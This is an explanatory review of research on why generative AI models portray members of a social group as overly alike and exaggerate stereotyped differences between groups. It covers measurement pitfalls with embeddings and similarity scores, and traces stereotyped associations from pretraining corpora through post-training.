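# Why generative AI makes members of a group look alike: the mechanisms behind homogeneity and stereotyping

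## What has to be explained: too little variety within groups and too much difference between them

Generative AI models produce text and images by reproducing statistical patterns in large collections of human writing and pictures. People use them to write stories about characters of a given nationality, illustrate occupations, and simulate survey respondents of a given age, party or religion. Researchers who compare these portrayals with one another or with real people repeatedly report two faults. The models portray members of the same group as more alike than they are, and often exaggerate the differences between groups, usually in line with a familiar stereotype. These faults often appear together but may have different causes.

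For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fifty times for a 1,500-word "potential Norwegian story". Twenty of the stories had the title "The Whispering Pines". In most of the fifty, a heroine (usually a Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin) lives in a small village by a fjord or mountain, or has just come back to it from the city. She meets a guardian spirit in the forest, who warns her that nature is out of balance, and she restores the balance, often by organising the community. Rettberg and Wigers point out that Freya is a very rare name in Norway today, and that the best-known Norwegian folktales have nearly the opposite plot, in which the hero Askeladden leaves an oppressive family, wins a princess by cunning and never considers going back.

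We need to explain both why fifty requests produced nearly the same story and why that story had fjords and forest spirits rather than a salmon farm or a divorce in Oslo. A model could produce fifty different clichés about Norway, or the same cliché-free story fifty times, so an explanation of the repetition may not explain the clichés, or vice versa.

### Three patterns

Rettberg and Wigers collected fifty stories for each of 236 countries, so the Norwegian stories can be compared with others. Fourteen of the American stories have the title "The Last Train Home". They contain no spirits, but as in the Norwegian stories, someone returns to a small town and revives it with a community event. A story for Ghana has much the same plot. "Whispering pines" is also the most frequent noun phrase in the stories for Andorra. So a good part of the uniformity in the Norwegian stories is shared across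 countries rather than specific to Norwegians.

General sameness means that all of a model's outputs are alike, whomever they portray, even when the prompt names no group. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using bare requests such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just eleven words, among them "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse". *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared ten models with people who had posted stories in response to prompts on a Reddit writing forum, and found the models' narratives consistently more similar to each other. Sameness is a fault only where people differ; as Dhingra (2026) observes in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, nobody wants a variety of answers to a question about the capital of France.

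Homogeneity bias means that a model's outputs about one group vary less than its outputs about another. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, found it in ChatGPT's texts about American racial groups. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports another example, in a model that its developers had further trained on the World Values Survey, a questionnaire about beliefs and values used in dozens of countries. The model kept 70 to 87% of the spread in real people's answers for Western, rich, democratic countries, but only 11% for Nigeria. A cause that reduces variety equally in every group cannot produce such a gap by itself, so something must reduce variety more for Nigeria.

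Between-group exaggeration means that outputs for two groups differ more than the real groups do. Measuring it requires human data, since the groups may really differ, and the evidence so far is mixed. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four open-weight models answer survey questions as residents of various countries. When the prompt named only the country, the divergence between countries was 184–501% of the human figure. When the prompt gave a detailed persona, it was 14–59%. Both ranges need to be interpreted with caution. When Chae and colleagues tested their index on real data by increasing every country's deviation from the average by 50%, it rose to 231–254%, so an index of 500% indicates a gap much smaller than fivefold. The index also compares whole distributions of answers, so it can rise just because the answers within each country become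 more alike. And the detailed personas drew their attributes from a fixed list that ignored the country, which would reduce national differences regardless of how the model behaved.

Stronger models underestimated the differences between groups when given a different task. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how acceptable the average person in each of 90 societies would find 150 everyday scenarios. The models' estimates varied between societies by less than half as much as the survey averages did. This does not contradict the results of Chae and colleagues, whose models were impersonating respondents rather than estimating averages, but it does show that language models do not exaggerate group differences on every task.

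A single experiment can also find too little variety within groups without too much difference between them. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model gave associations under prompts such as "You are a Republican". Its associations were more alike within each group than people's were, but they were nearly as alike across groups as within them.

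How different the groups look also depends on which words are measured. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) generated children's stories for 193 nationalities with five models. A classifier could tell the nationality of a GPT-4o Mini story almost every time. After the researchers masked the 11% of words with the strongest national associations (first names, foods, sports), the classifier did no better than guessing, and the masked stories shared more phrasing across countries than the originals.

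### Splitting the variance

For answers on a numerical scale, a standard identity separates variety within groups from difference between them. Let Y be a person's answer and G the group that the person belongs to. The law of total variance is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G])

The first term on the right is the average variance within groups. The second is the variance of the group means around the overall mean. Dividing the second term by the total variance gives the share of variance that group membership explains, which measures how much knowing a person's group helps predict their answer.

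In this example, two groups of equal size answer on a five-point scale. Among people, the group means are 2.8 and 3.2, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.0. Each mean lies 0.2 from the overall mean of 3.0, so the variance between groups is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance within groups is 1.0² = 1.00, so group membership explains 0.04 / 1.04, or about 4%, of the total variance. If a model simulates the same people with means of 2.4 and 3.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance is 0.36 between groups and 0.25 within them, and group membership explains 0.36 / 0.61, or about 59%. The middle rows of the table change the means and the standard deviation one at a time.

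| | Group means | Standard deviation within groups | Variance between | Variance within | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.8 and 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 4% |
| Only the spread halves | 2.8 and 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Only the gap triples | 2.4 and 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Model (both) | 2.4 and 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 59% |

Reducing variety within groups or exaggerating the difference between them makes group membership look more important to people's answers than it is, and the combined effect is much larger than the sum of the two separate effects. If the answers are roughly bell-shaped, a random member of the lower-scoring group outscores a random member of the higher-scoring group about 39% of the time among real people, but less than 5% of the time in the model.

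Real models show a similar pattern. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents and had them answer fourteen policy questions. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 2.23 times the human gap, the standard deviation within parties was 0.41 times the human one, and party explained 7.56 times as much variance as it does among people. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 1.84 times the human one and party explained 3.18 times as much variance, but the spread within parties was close to the human level, at 0.91. When two samples of real people were compared, the ratio for variance explained never exceeded 1.20. Qwen's excess therefore comes mostly from exaggerating the difference between parties, while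 the GPT model also shows far too little variety within them. The comparison between the two models is imperfect, because the GPT model answered all the questions in one go and Qwen did not.

The share alone is therefore a poor guide to causes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, report that political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the answers of the models they tested. The 67% could come from parties that stand too far apart, from partisans who all agree with one another, or from both. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measure the two effects separately. They divide the model's standard deviation within a group by the human one, and the model's distance between two groups by the human distance. In the worked example, these ratios are 0.5 and 3.

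A simulation can match the variance within a real group without reproducing what causes it. Real partisans differ from one another, but each mostly gives the same answer when asked again ten days later. A simulation can produce the same spread by having every simulated partisan answer partly at random. Bang and colleagues found that common remedies for uniformity work mainly in this way. On Qwen, these remedies left the consistency of repeated answers at 33–59% of the human level.

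Variance also measures only how tightly stories cluster and how far apart the clusters are, not what the stories are about. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) had four chatbots continue stories about characters with South African names. Characters with Black African names tended to live in a township or on the edge of a city, with money trouble and a family making sacrifices. Characters with Afrikaner names got bursaries, timetables and an engineering society to join. The study is small (96 stories, interpreted by its two authors without a formal count), but it shows a difference in content that variance can't explain: hardship goes with one set of names and plans with another.

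### The same perception in people

Psychologists knew long before language models existed that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Lee and colleagues review findings of this tendency for gender, age, race, political orientation and even college majors. Researchers may measure it by asking how similar a group's members are to each other or how well they fit the group's stereotype, which is close to the distinction between variety and content drawn above.

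The obvious explanation for why people see members of other groups as alike is familiarity. The blog post *Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* gives the example of a school class that splits into children who play sports and children who play board games. Each board-game player knows the other board-game players as individuals but thinks that "all the sports kids are alike". *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) summarises a second explanation, that people sort others into categories because it is quick and then apply their expectations of the category to each new member.

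Lee and colleagues recount later studies in which members of dominant groups saw outsiders as more uniform, but members of subordinate groups tended to see *their own* group as more uniform than the dominant one. Familiarity alone does not explain this pattern, because it predicts that every group sees itself as the more varied one. Psychologists have therefore put more weight on status and power. One reading is that people pay close attention to individuals who have power over them and rely on group categories for everyone else.

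A language model has no group of its own and nobody to be wary of, so none of this applies to it directly. But if people know some groups less well, or write about them mostly as categories, a model trained on their writing may describe those groups the same way. This is a hypothesis, and later stages of the model's development could produce the same result even if the training texts did not.

### From training text to finished output

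In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, developers gather a large corpus, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model until it predicts each next token well from the tokens before it. Developers also decide whose writing counts for how much. For GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model whose data mix Rettberg and Wigers reproduce, training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the much larger collection of web pages. Pretraining produces a base model, which would acquire its faults through association. If the corpus links Norway with fjords, or certain names with poverty, the model's predictions will too. If the corpus contains little about a group beyond a few stock themes, the predictions will also be narrow. If this account is right, the faults should already be present in base models, and models with similar corpora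 should share them.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, then rewarding it for answers that human raters, or models used in their place, rate more highly. This can cause mode collapse, in which the model's outputs concentrate on a few likely answers. One proposed reason is typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text regardless of its quality. This would explain general sameness, but it would explain homogeneity bias only if the narrowing affects some groups more than others. Researchers test this explanation by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same task.

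The user's prompt comes next. A persona prompt tells the model to write as, or about, a person with stated attributes. Writers seldom mention that a character is white or that a judge is a man, so mentioning a marked identity, one that departs from an assumed default, may suggest that the text should be about that identity, which can lead to caricature. A longer profile may instead pull the answers towards the group centroid, the typical answer of the people who fit the description. Either effect should appear or disappear as the prompt's wording changes, even though the model stays the same.

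Given the prompt, the model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The sampler then picks one token, the model adds it to the text, and the whole computation runs again. An early choice therefore shapes what follows: once a title begins with "The Whispering", the story is already half on its way into the forest. Most samplers have a setting called temperature, T, which enters like this:

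pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 the probabilities are the model's own. A lower temperature sharpens them in favour of the likeliest tokens, and a higher one flattens them. The usual measure of how evenly the probability is spread is entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest, at log₂ of the number of outcomes, when all are equally likely. Unlike variance, it can be calculated without a numerical scale, so it suits names, titles and unordered survey answers. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a normalised form of entropy for unordered survey answers.

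Suppose a model naming a Norwegian heroine gives Freya a probability of 0.6, Astrid 0.3 and Ingrid 0.1. The entropy is 1.30 bits, out of a possible 1.58. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy falls to 0.86 bits. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the entropy rises to 1.50 bits. Freya remains the most likely name in each case because temperature never changes the order of the tokens. A temperature below 1 can therefore make Freya more frequent than it would be under the model's original probabilities, but it cannot explain why Freya was the most likely name to begin with.

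Most image generators instead use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture is left. The sampler, which controls those steps, may also favour what is already common. If a model has learned that most pictures of an occupation show men, it could then draw men even more often than they appear in its training data.

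## How sameness is measured, and whether the measure creates it

Each of these stages could make a model's texts about one group more alike than its texts about another. But researchers could also find such a difference where none exists, because of the procedure they use to score how similar two texts are. If that procedure gives higher scores to texts about certain groups regardless of what those texts contain, homogeneity bias is at least partly a measurement error, and the training data won't explain that part.

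### Comparing embeddings

The usual procedure relies on sentence embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text. A second language model, the encoder, produces it, and texts with similar meaning or wording should get similar lists. If a and b are the embeddings of two texts, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

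Lee and colleagues applied this method to texts that ChatGPT (then running on gpt-3.5-turbo) wrote in July 2023. The model is long out of date, but researchers still use the design. The prompts had the form "Write a 30-word story about an Asian American woman", with four racial groups, two genders and thirteen formats, including biographies, social media profiles and horror stories. Each prompt produced 500 texts, which makes 52,000 in total. Within each prompt, the researchers compared every text with every other, which gives 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs per prompt and almost 13 million overall. They rescaled the similarities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fitted a regression:

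similarity = format baseline + race + gender + (race × gender) + error

Each format gets its own baseline because texts in some formats, such as self-introductions, may be more alike regardless of whom they describe. The last term before the error term lets the effect of gender differ between racial groups.

Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about White Americans. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more alike than texts about men. Even the largest gap is modest. If similarity scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

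The racial gaps appeared with all seven versions of the embeddings the researchers tried. The gender gap was less stable. In the main analysis, texts about White women and White men were equally uniform. The women's texts scored as slightly more alike with one alternative encoder, and the men's texts scored as more alike with two others. The direction of the gender gap also changed between encoders for Asian Americans.

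All of these conflicting results were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that means little because the regression treats the 13 million pairs as independent observations. The pairs come from only 52,000 texts, and each text appears in 499 of them, so one odd text shifts 499 similarities. This makes the regression's standard errors far too small. The agreement between encoders on race is better evidence than any of the p-values.

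### What else can raise a similarity score

Encoders also learn from human writing and may pick up the same stereotypes as the model under study. Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, raise this objection to the earlier work by two of the same researchers. An encoder that associates Hispanic Americans with a few themes might place any two texts about Hispanic Americans close together, even if one is about tax law and the other about surfing.

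A simpler problem is that two texts containing the words "Hispanic American woman" resemble each other just because they share those words, and a model may repeat such words more often for some groups than for others. Lee and colleagues therefore removed all words that signal race or gender and repeated the analysis. The racial gaps barely changed (0.34, 0.28 and 0.18). This is also evidence against the idea that the encoder was reacting to the group labels, although other details in a text can still reveal the group.

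Text length also affects measured similarity. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With DeBERTa, an encoder from the same family as the BERT model in the ChatGPT study, average similarity among the same comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. Encoders of this kind, which aren't trained to compare sentences, give high scores to almost any two texts. Random pairs of comments averaged 0.924, and in the ChatGPT study, ten random pairs of stories about a White American man all scored between 0.81 and 0.91.

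Liu and Shu rated 31 studies for their exposure to this problem and put the ChatGPT study among the exposed ones. The rating means only that the conditions for an error are present, and in this case the risk looks small. ChatGPT's texts averaged 26.6 words with a standard deviation of 2.7, which leaves little room for differences in length between groups. Also, all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the encoders that reproduced the racial gaps, gave scores that hardly changed when Liu and Shu cut the comments, staying between 0.125 and 0.151.

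A high score is harder to interpret. Two biographies may be alike because the people lead similar lives or because the sentences have the same structure. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 90 pairs of chatbot answers for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form. A modern encoder's scores correlated with the ratings of meaning at 0.417 but did not correlate significantly with the ratings of form. Using the same encoder to match the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation with meaning to 0.606. So a single score for a whole text roughly indicates whether two texts share a meaning, but it is a poor guide to whether people will find them written alike.

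Lee and colleagues used a statistical model to sort their texts into fifteen topics and find out what made them alike. Two topics about hardship dominated 42% of the texts about African Americans, 26% of those about Asian Americans and 19% of those about Hispanic Americans, but only 4% of those about White Americans. Hardship doesn't explain the whole effect, because gaps of 0.15, 0.16 and 0.30 remained when the researchers told ChatGPT not to mention it. The bias also appeared in stories about a chef cooking for a loved one.

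By the same topic model, ChatGPT's texts about White Americans were instead the least varied. The five most common topics covered 70% of those texts, compared with 68% for African Americans, 57% for Asian Americans and 54% for Hispanic Americans. The researchers conclude that the embeddings captured finer similarities of meaning or syntax. Their most similar pair of stories about African American men fits this: both begin "In a world divided by prejudice, he", and then one man "shattered stereotypes" while the other "defied stereotypes". Such repetition is a fault, but a narrower one than portraying a group's lives as all the same.

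Later studies found similar patterns in other models. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, measured sentence similarity and observed the bias across six models. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports lower semantic diversity in self-descriptions by nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. These results make it unlikely that the original finding was a quirk of one version of ChatGPT, but they do less to rule out errors that similarity scores share.

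### Counting answers instead of comparing texts

Lee and Lai avoided encoders altogether by asking for answers short enough to count. Their measure, the probability of differentiation, comes from psychological research on how varied people think a group is. It is the probability that two answers drawn at random will differ:

P_d = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in category i. Squaring a share gives the probability that both draws land in that category, so the sum of the squares is the probability that the two answers match. If a model names four sports equally often, P_d = 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. If it names one sport 85% of the time and the other three 5% each, P_d = 1 − (0.7225 + 3 × 0.0025) = 0.27.

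Like variance, P_d doesn't depend on what the answers are, so a set of answers that is 85% basketball scores the same as one that is 85% golf. It also counts any two different answers as equally different, so tennis is as far from table tennis as it is from chess.

Lee and Lai gave GPT-4 sentences such as "An American person named Tanisha is playing a sport" and asked for the sport in a single word or expression. They covered 18 situations, including eating, commuting, reading and dreaming. They used 15 first names for each of the eight groups from the earlier study, and GPT-4 completed each sentence 50 times per name, giving 6,000 answers per situation.

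The earlier pattern did not reappear. Answers for White Americans were less varied than those for another racial group in eight to ten situations and more varied in eight to ten, depending on the group compared. Answers for men were less varied than those for women in nine situations, more varied in eight and equally varied in one. None of the average differences was distinguishable from zero, but the estimates were very uncertain. For White and African Americans, the 95% interval ran from −2.02 to 0.30 standard deviations, so the data would also fit a substantial bias opposite to the one expected.

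The researchers then changed one feature of the experiment at a time and checked whether each of the 72 original effects (four group comparisons in 18 situations) fell within the new confidence interval. They expected about 83% to do so if the effects were stable. Only one did when they replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and only one did when they replaced names with group labels. Even when they changed only the word "person" to "individual", just seven did. They called homogeneity bias brittle because a trivial edit to the prompt changed which groups looked uniform in which situations.

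This test is strict because thousands of answers per comparison make the confidence intervals narrow. An effect that shrinks by a third fails the test, just as one that changes direction does. The low counts therefore show that effect sizes are unstable, but not how often effects changed direction.

The names may also have hidden some uniformity. The list for Asian men includes Sandeep, Tuan, Xin and Tae, which suggest Indian, Vietnamese, Chinese and Korean families. A model could give each of them a stereotyped meal and still score well for variety across the group. Group labels avoid this problem. With labels, the answers for White Americans were more varied on average than those for Asian Americans (by 5.27 standard deviations) and Hispanic Americans (by 3.95), but the intervals for these differences also included zero.

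When Lee and Lai used more open prompts that didn't tie the sentences to a particular situation, answers were consistently more varied for men than for women, by 1.52 standard deviations on average, but showed no racial gap. They suggest that a model may describe groups with equal variety when the prompt sets the topic, but default to stereotypical topics when the prompt leaves the topic open. That would partly explain why the two studies differ, though the ChatGPT texts about cooking were more alike for minority groups even with the topic fixed.

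Lee and Lai also suggest that the bias in earlier work may have come from the encoders. Their results are consistent with this but do not establish it, because one-word answers leave out the phrasing and plot that made the ChatGPT texts alike. Even an unbiased encoder could detect a difference in 30-word stories that does not exist in the names of sports.

### Choosing which differences matter

If embeddings, topics and one-word answers can rank the same groups differently, it may be a mistake to ask how diverse a model's outputs are without saying in what respect. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that diversity has no meaning until someone chooses which differences matter in a given context. "Man bites dog" is close to "Dog bites man" in syntax but not in meaning, and no general measure of similarity can determine which comparison is relevant.

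In this framework, the people concerned first choose a set of features, called structures, and a way to score each text from 0 to 1 on every feature. The average scores over all the texts that a model might produce from a prompt are its default. The deviance of a single text y is its distance from that default:

δ(y) = √[(1/n) Σᵢ (αᵢ(y) − ᾱᵢ)²]

Here n is the number of features, αᵢ(y) is the text's score on feature i, and ᾱᵢ is the average score on that feature. Outputs are homogenised when a few features dominate the default and individual texts differ little from it.

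To demonstrate this, Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, write 201 short love stories about a nurse in each of several conditions. In one condition, the stories had no set opening. In the others, the model had to continue from "At the altar, the nurse and", either alone or followed by "his partner", "her partner" or "their partner". Three other models scored the stories on whether the nurse was male or female and whether the couple was different-sex or same-sex. The table gives the average scores.

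| Opening | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | 0.726 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.023 | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.033 |
| … "his partner" | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.683 | 0.199 |
| … "her partner" | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.007 |
| … "their partner" | 0.035 | 0.791 | 0.899 | 0.007 |

Unless the prompt called for one, the model almost never wrote about a male nurse. The words "his partner" produced far more same-sex couples than "her partner" did, so the word "partner" alone cannot explain the increase. In some stories, the model kept the nurse female despite the word "his" by introducing a man called Marcus and making his bride, Sarah, the nurse.

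The reported average deviance score for the "his partner" stories is 0.622, but the formula cannot give an average above about 0.39 with the feature scores in the table. The calculation may have left out the division by n, which would double every deviance score without changing their order. The feature scores do not depend on this formula.

A single similarity score for all the stories would not have revealed the link between male nurses and same-sex couples. But the four features miss other patterns, including that the nurse in the freely written stories is almost always called Sarah. Whoever chooses the features decides which kinds of sameness the study can find. Rios-Sialer wants the affected communities to take part in this choice, and notes that some minorities may prefer not to be visible at all.

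Even after researchers choose which feature to compare, the result can depend on how they count. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors for time from fifteen models and recorded what each one compared time to. About 80% mentioned a river. The effective number of comparisons, meaning the number of equally common comparisons that would give the same entropy, was 6.23. But 132 of the responses offered several metaphors. Among the responses that gave only one, the effective number was only 1.86.

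### Checks on the measurement

A similarity score can only be interpreted against a baseline. In their 2025 paper on an "Artificial Hivemind", Jiang and colleagues treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign that answers had converged, and compared it with a typical value of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this work by measuring answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Studies of homogeneity bias are less vulnerable to this problem because they use the same prompts for every group and measure only the gap between groups. But the gap alone doesn't show whether the more uniform group's texts are too uniform or the other group's texts are unusually varied.

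To find out how much of a result comes from text length, Liu and Shu replaced every comment in their data with a random one of about the same length. This placebo reproduced 81% of an apparent difference between conservative and liberal forums that Liu had reported earlier. A similar placebo could test an encoder for social bias. Researchers would change only the words that identify the group in a set of texts, then compute the similarities again. Any difference in similarity between the two versions would have to come from the encoder.

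Some corrections create new errors. Because embeddings crowd together, researchers often subtract the average embedding from each one and rescale the remainder to a standard length. Liu and Shu applied this correction to stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers who received an idea from an AI produced more similar stories. The correction reversed the result because the AI-assisted stories were close to the average, so little remained after the subtraction, and the rescaling magnified that remainder. The same could happen when a model's texts about one group are more typical than its texts about another. Liu and Shu recommend measuring each text's squared distance from its group's average without rescaling, comparing texts of similar length, and repeating the analysis with several encoders.

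Image studies need similar precautions. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) subtracts the average similarity between groups from the average similarity within a group, and uses separate embeddings for whole images and for faces. Faces may be alike partly because members of a racial group share physical features, but those features would not explain similar settings.

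Researchers should also test different prompts, since replacing "person" with "individual" changed Lee and Lai's results. A finding about a group should hold across many wordings and situations, and its margin of error should reflect the variation between them.

Finally, people have to judge whether the texts are alike. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that such judges rate text more favorably when it resembles their own, and that their ratings change with the wording of the question. They recommend collecting human ratings of similarity and testing every automatic measure against them. They also recommend collecting human answers to the same prompts to see how varied people are, but this has become difficult. In a small pilot with crowdsourced workers, they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

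## Associations learned in pretraining and shared across models

Researchers can look for a stereotyped association in the training corpus by counting how often words for a group and a trait occur together. Unlike a similarity score, this count doesn't depend on an encoder. If the corpus causes the association in a model, changing the corpus should change the association.

### How prediction turns word counts into associations

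In pretraining, the model incurs a penalty of −log p at each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, and training reduces the average penalty. Suppose a corpus continues the words "The nurse said that" with "she" 90% of the time and with "he" 10% of the time. If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" the rest, its average penalty is

L(q) = −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

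The slope of this curve is zero where 0.9 / q = 0.1 / (1 − q), which gives q = 0.9. The model therefore does best by reproducing the proportions in the corpus, whether or not nine in ten real nurses are women.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching a lopsided corpus, but not for exaggerating the imbalance. A model that gave "she" a probability of 0.99 would incur an average penalty about 44% higher than one that matched the corpus. So when Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never wrote about a male nurse in Rios-Sialer's experiment, either its training texts contained almost no male nurses or something other than pretraining exaggerated the pattern.

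Few sentences occur often enough for a model to learn their continuations one by one, so it has to generalise from words that tend to appear near each other. The usual measure of that tendency is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words u and v appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))]

Suppose a word for a group appears in 1% of passages and a word for a trait in 0.1%. If the two words were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.001% of passages. If they appear together in 0.004%, four times the chance rate, the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The trait word still appears in only 0.4% of the passages that mention the group. PMI measures how much more often two words appear together than expected by chance, so it can be high even when the trait is rare in writing about the group.

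### Following the associations through training

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied when models acquire such associations. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training. Many came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two open model families whose training data researchers can inspect.

The tests were two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In a typical pair, one sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the other as full of diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length. A score of 50% is supposed to mean the model has no overall preference.

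In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the score rose most steeply within the first 130,000 training steps, or 6.8% of pretraining. In a separate run from the same starting weights, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the score rose even earlier. On CrowS-Pairs, it went from 46.1% before training to 57.7% after 20,000 steps, about 1% of the full pretraining run. The finished assistant, after all later training, scored 59.7%.

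Across the pretraining checkpoints, the model's CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.90 with its ability to predict the last word of a passage. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly.

Yahia and colleagues therefore also compared sentence pairs within each checkpoint. For each pair, they counted how often the group word appeared within 40 words of the stereotyped term and of its alternative in a sample of the model's training corpus. They then subtracted one PMI from the other:

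ΔPMI = PMI(group, stereotyped term) − PMI(group, alternative)

If models learn stereotypes from co-occurrence, they should favour the stereotyped sentence most strongly in the pairs with the highest ΔPMI. The researchers tested this with a rank correlation that controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no positive correlation. From step 2,000 onwards, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B both showed a significant positive correlation on both collections, and in OLMo it lasted through post-training. The correlation also held for most kinds of bias when the researchers tested each separately, including in the released base models, so no single kind explained the overall result.

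The scores need more caution than the correlation. Before training, when its weights were random, OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the pairs about religion and 27% of those about sexual orientation. A network with random weights gives nearly the same probability to every token, so its "preference" probably depends on how many tokens each sentence splits into. The finished assistant scored 44% on religion and 41% on sexual orientation. Scores below 50% are usually taken to mean that a model leans against the stereotypes, but training had moved this one a long way towards them, so the change during training is more informative than the final score.

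### Different seeds and different corpora

If the corpus causes these associations, models trained on the same texts should learn similar ones even when other conditions vary. Yahia and colleagues tested this with ten versions of Pythia 410M, trained on the same texts but in different orders and from different random starting weights. Their final scores ranged from 48.8 to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6 to 59.5% on StereoSet. Scores on individual topics varied more, with a range of 19 percentage points for physical appearance. But CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about physical appearance, so that range is a difference of 14 pairs.

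The researchers also compared 25 models with the same design but different training corpora. All 25 favoured the stereotyped sentences on average in both collections, scoring 52.0 to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and 59.4 to 63.7% on StereoSet. Each overall score has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so most differences between corpora are too small to interpret. Leaving Reddit out of one corpus, for instance, changed the overall scores by less than one point. It brought the gender scores closer to 50% but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two collections.

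Training on a small part of a large web corpus, the part a classifier had identified as educational, lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0% but lowered the StereoSet score by only two points. Filtering can therefore weaken some of the associations that these tests measure, but no corpus in the comparison removed them. This would be expected if the associations are found throughout most English writing rather than in a few bad sources.

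### What remains after post-training

Developers might remove an association in post-training. To check whether they had, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching to compare the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. In patching, researchers replace some of these numbers during a run and measure how the output changes.

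The procedure has three runs. In the first, the model reads both sentences of a pair normally. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the word that names the group, which weakens the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one of the original activations. If D is the average difference in log-probability between the stereotyped sentences and their alternatives, the share of the lost preference that the restored activation brings back is

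(D_restored − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

In the base models, restoring the group word's activation at the first layer recovered 58 to 82% of what the noise had removed.

The researchers then restored activations from the *other* version of the model, putting the base model's into the assistant and vice versa. This worked about as well, with the recovered share at the first layer differing by at most 0.024. The preferences also changed little in post-training. D fell by 2 to 4% for race, within the margin of error, and changed by between −9% and +14% for gender and profession.

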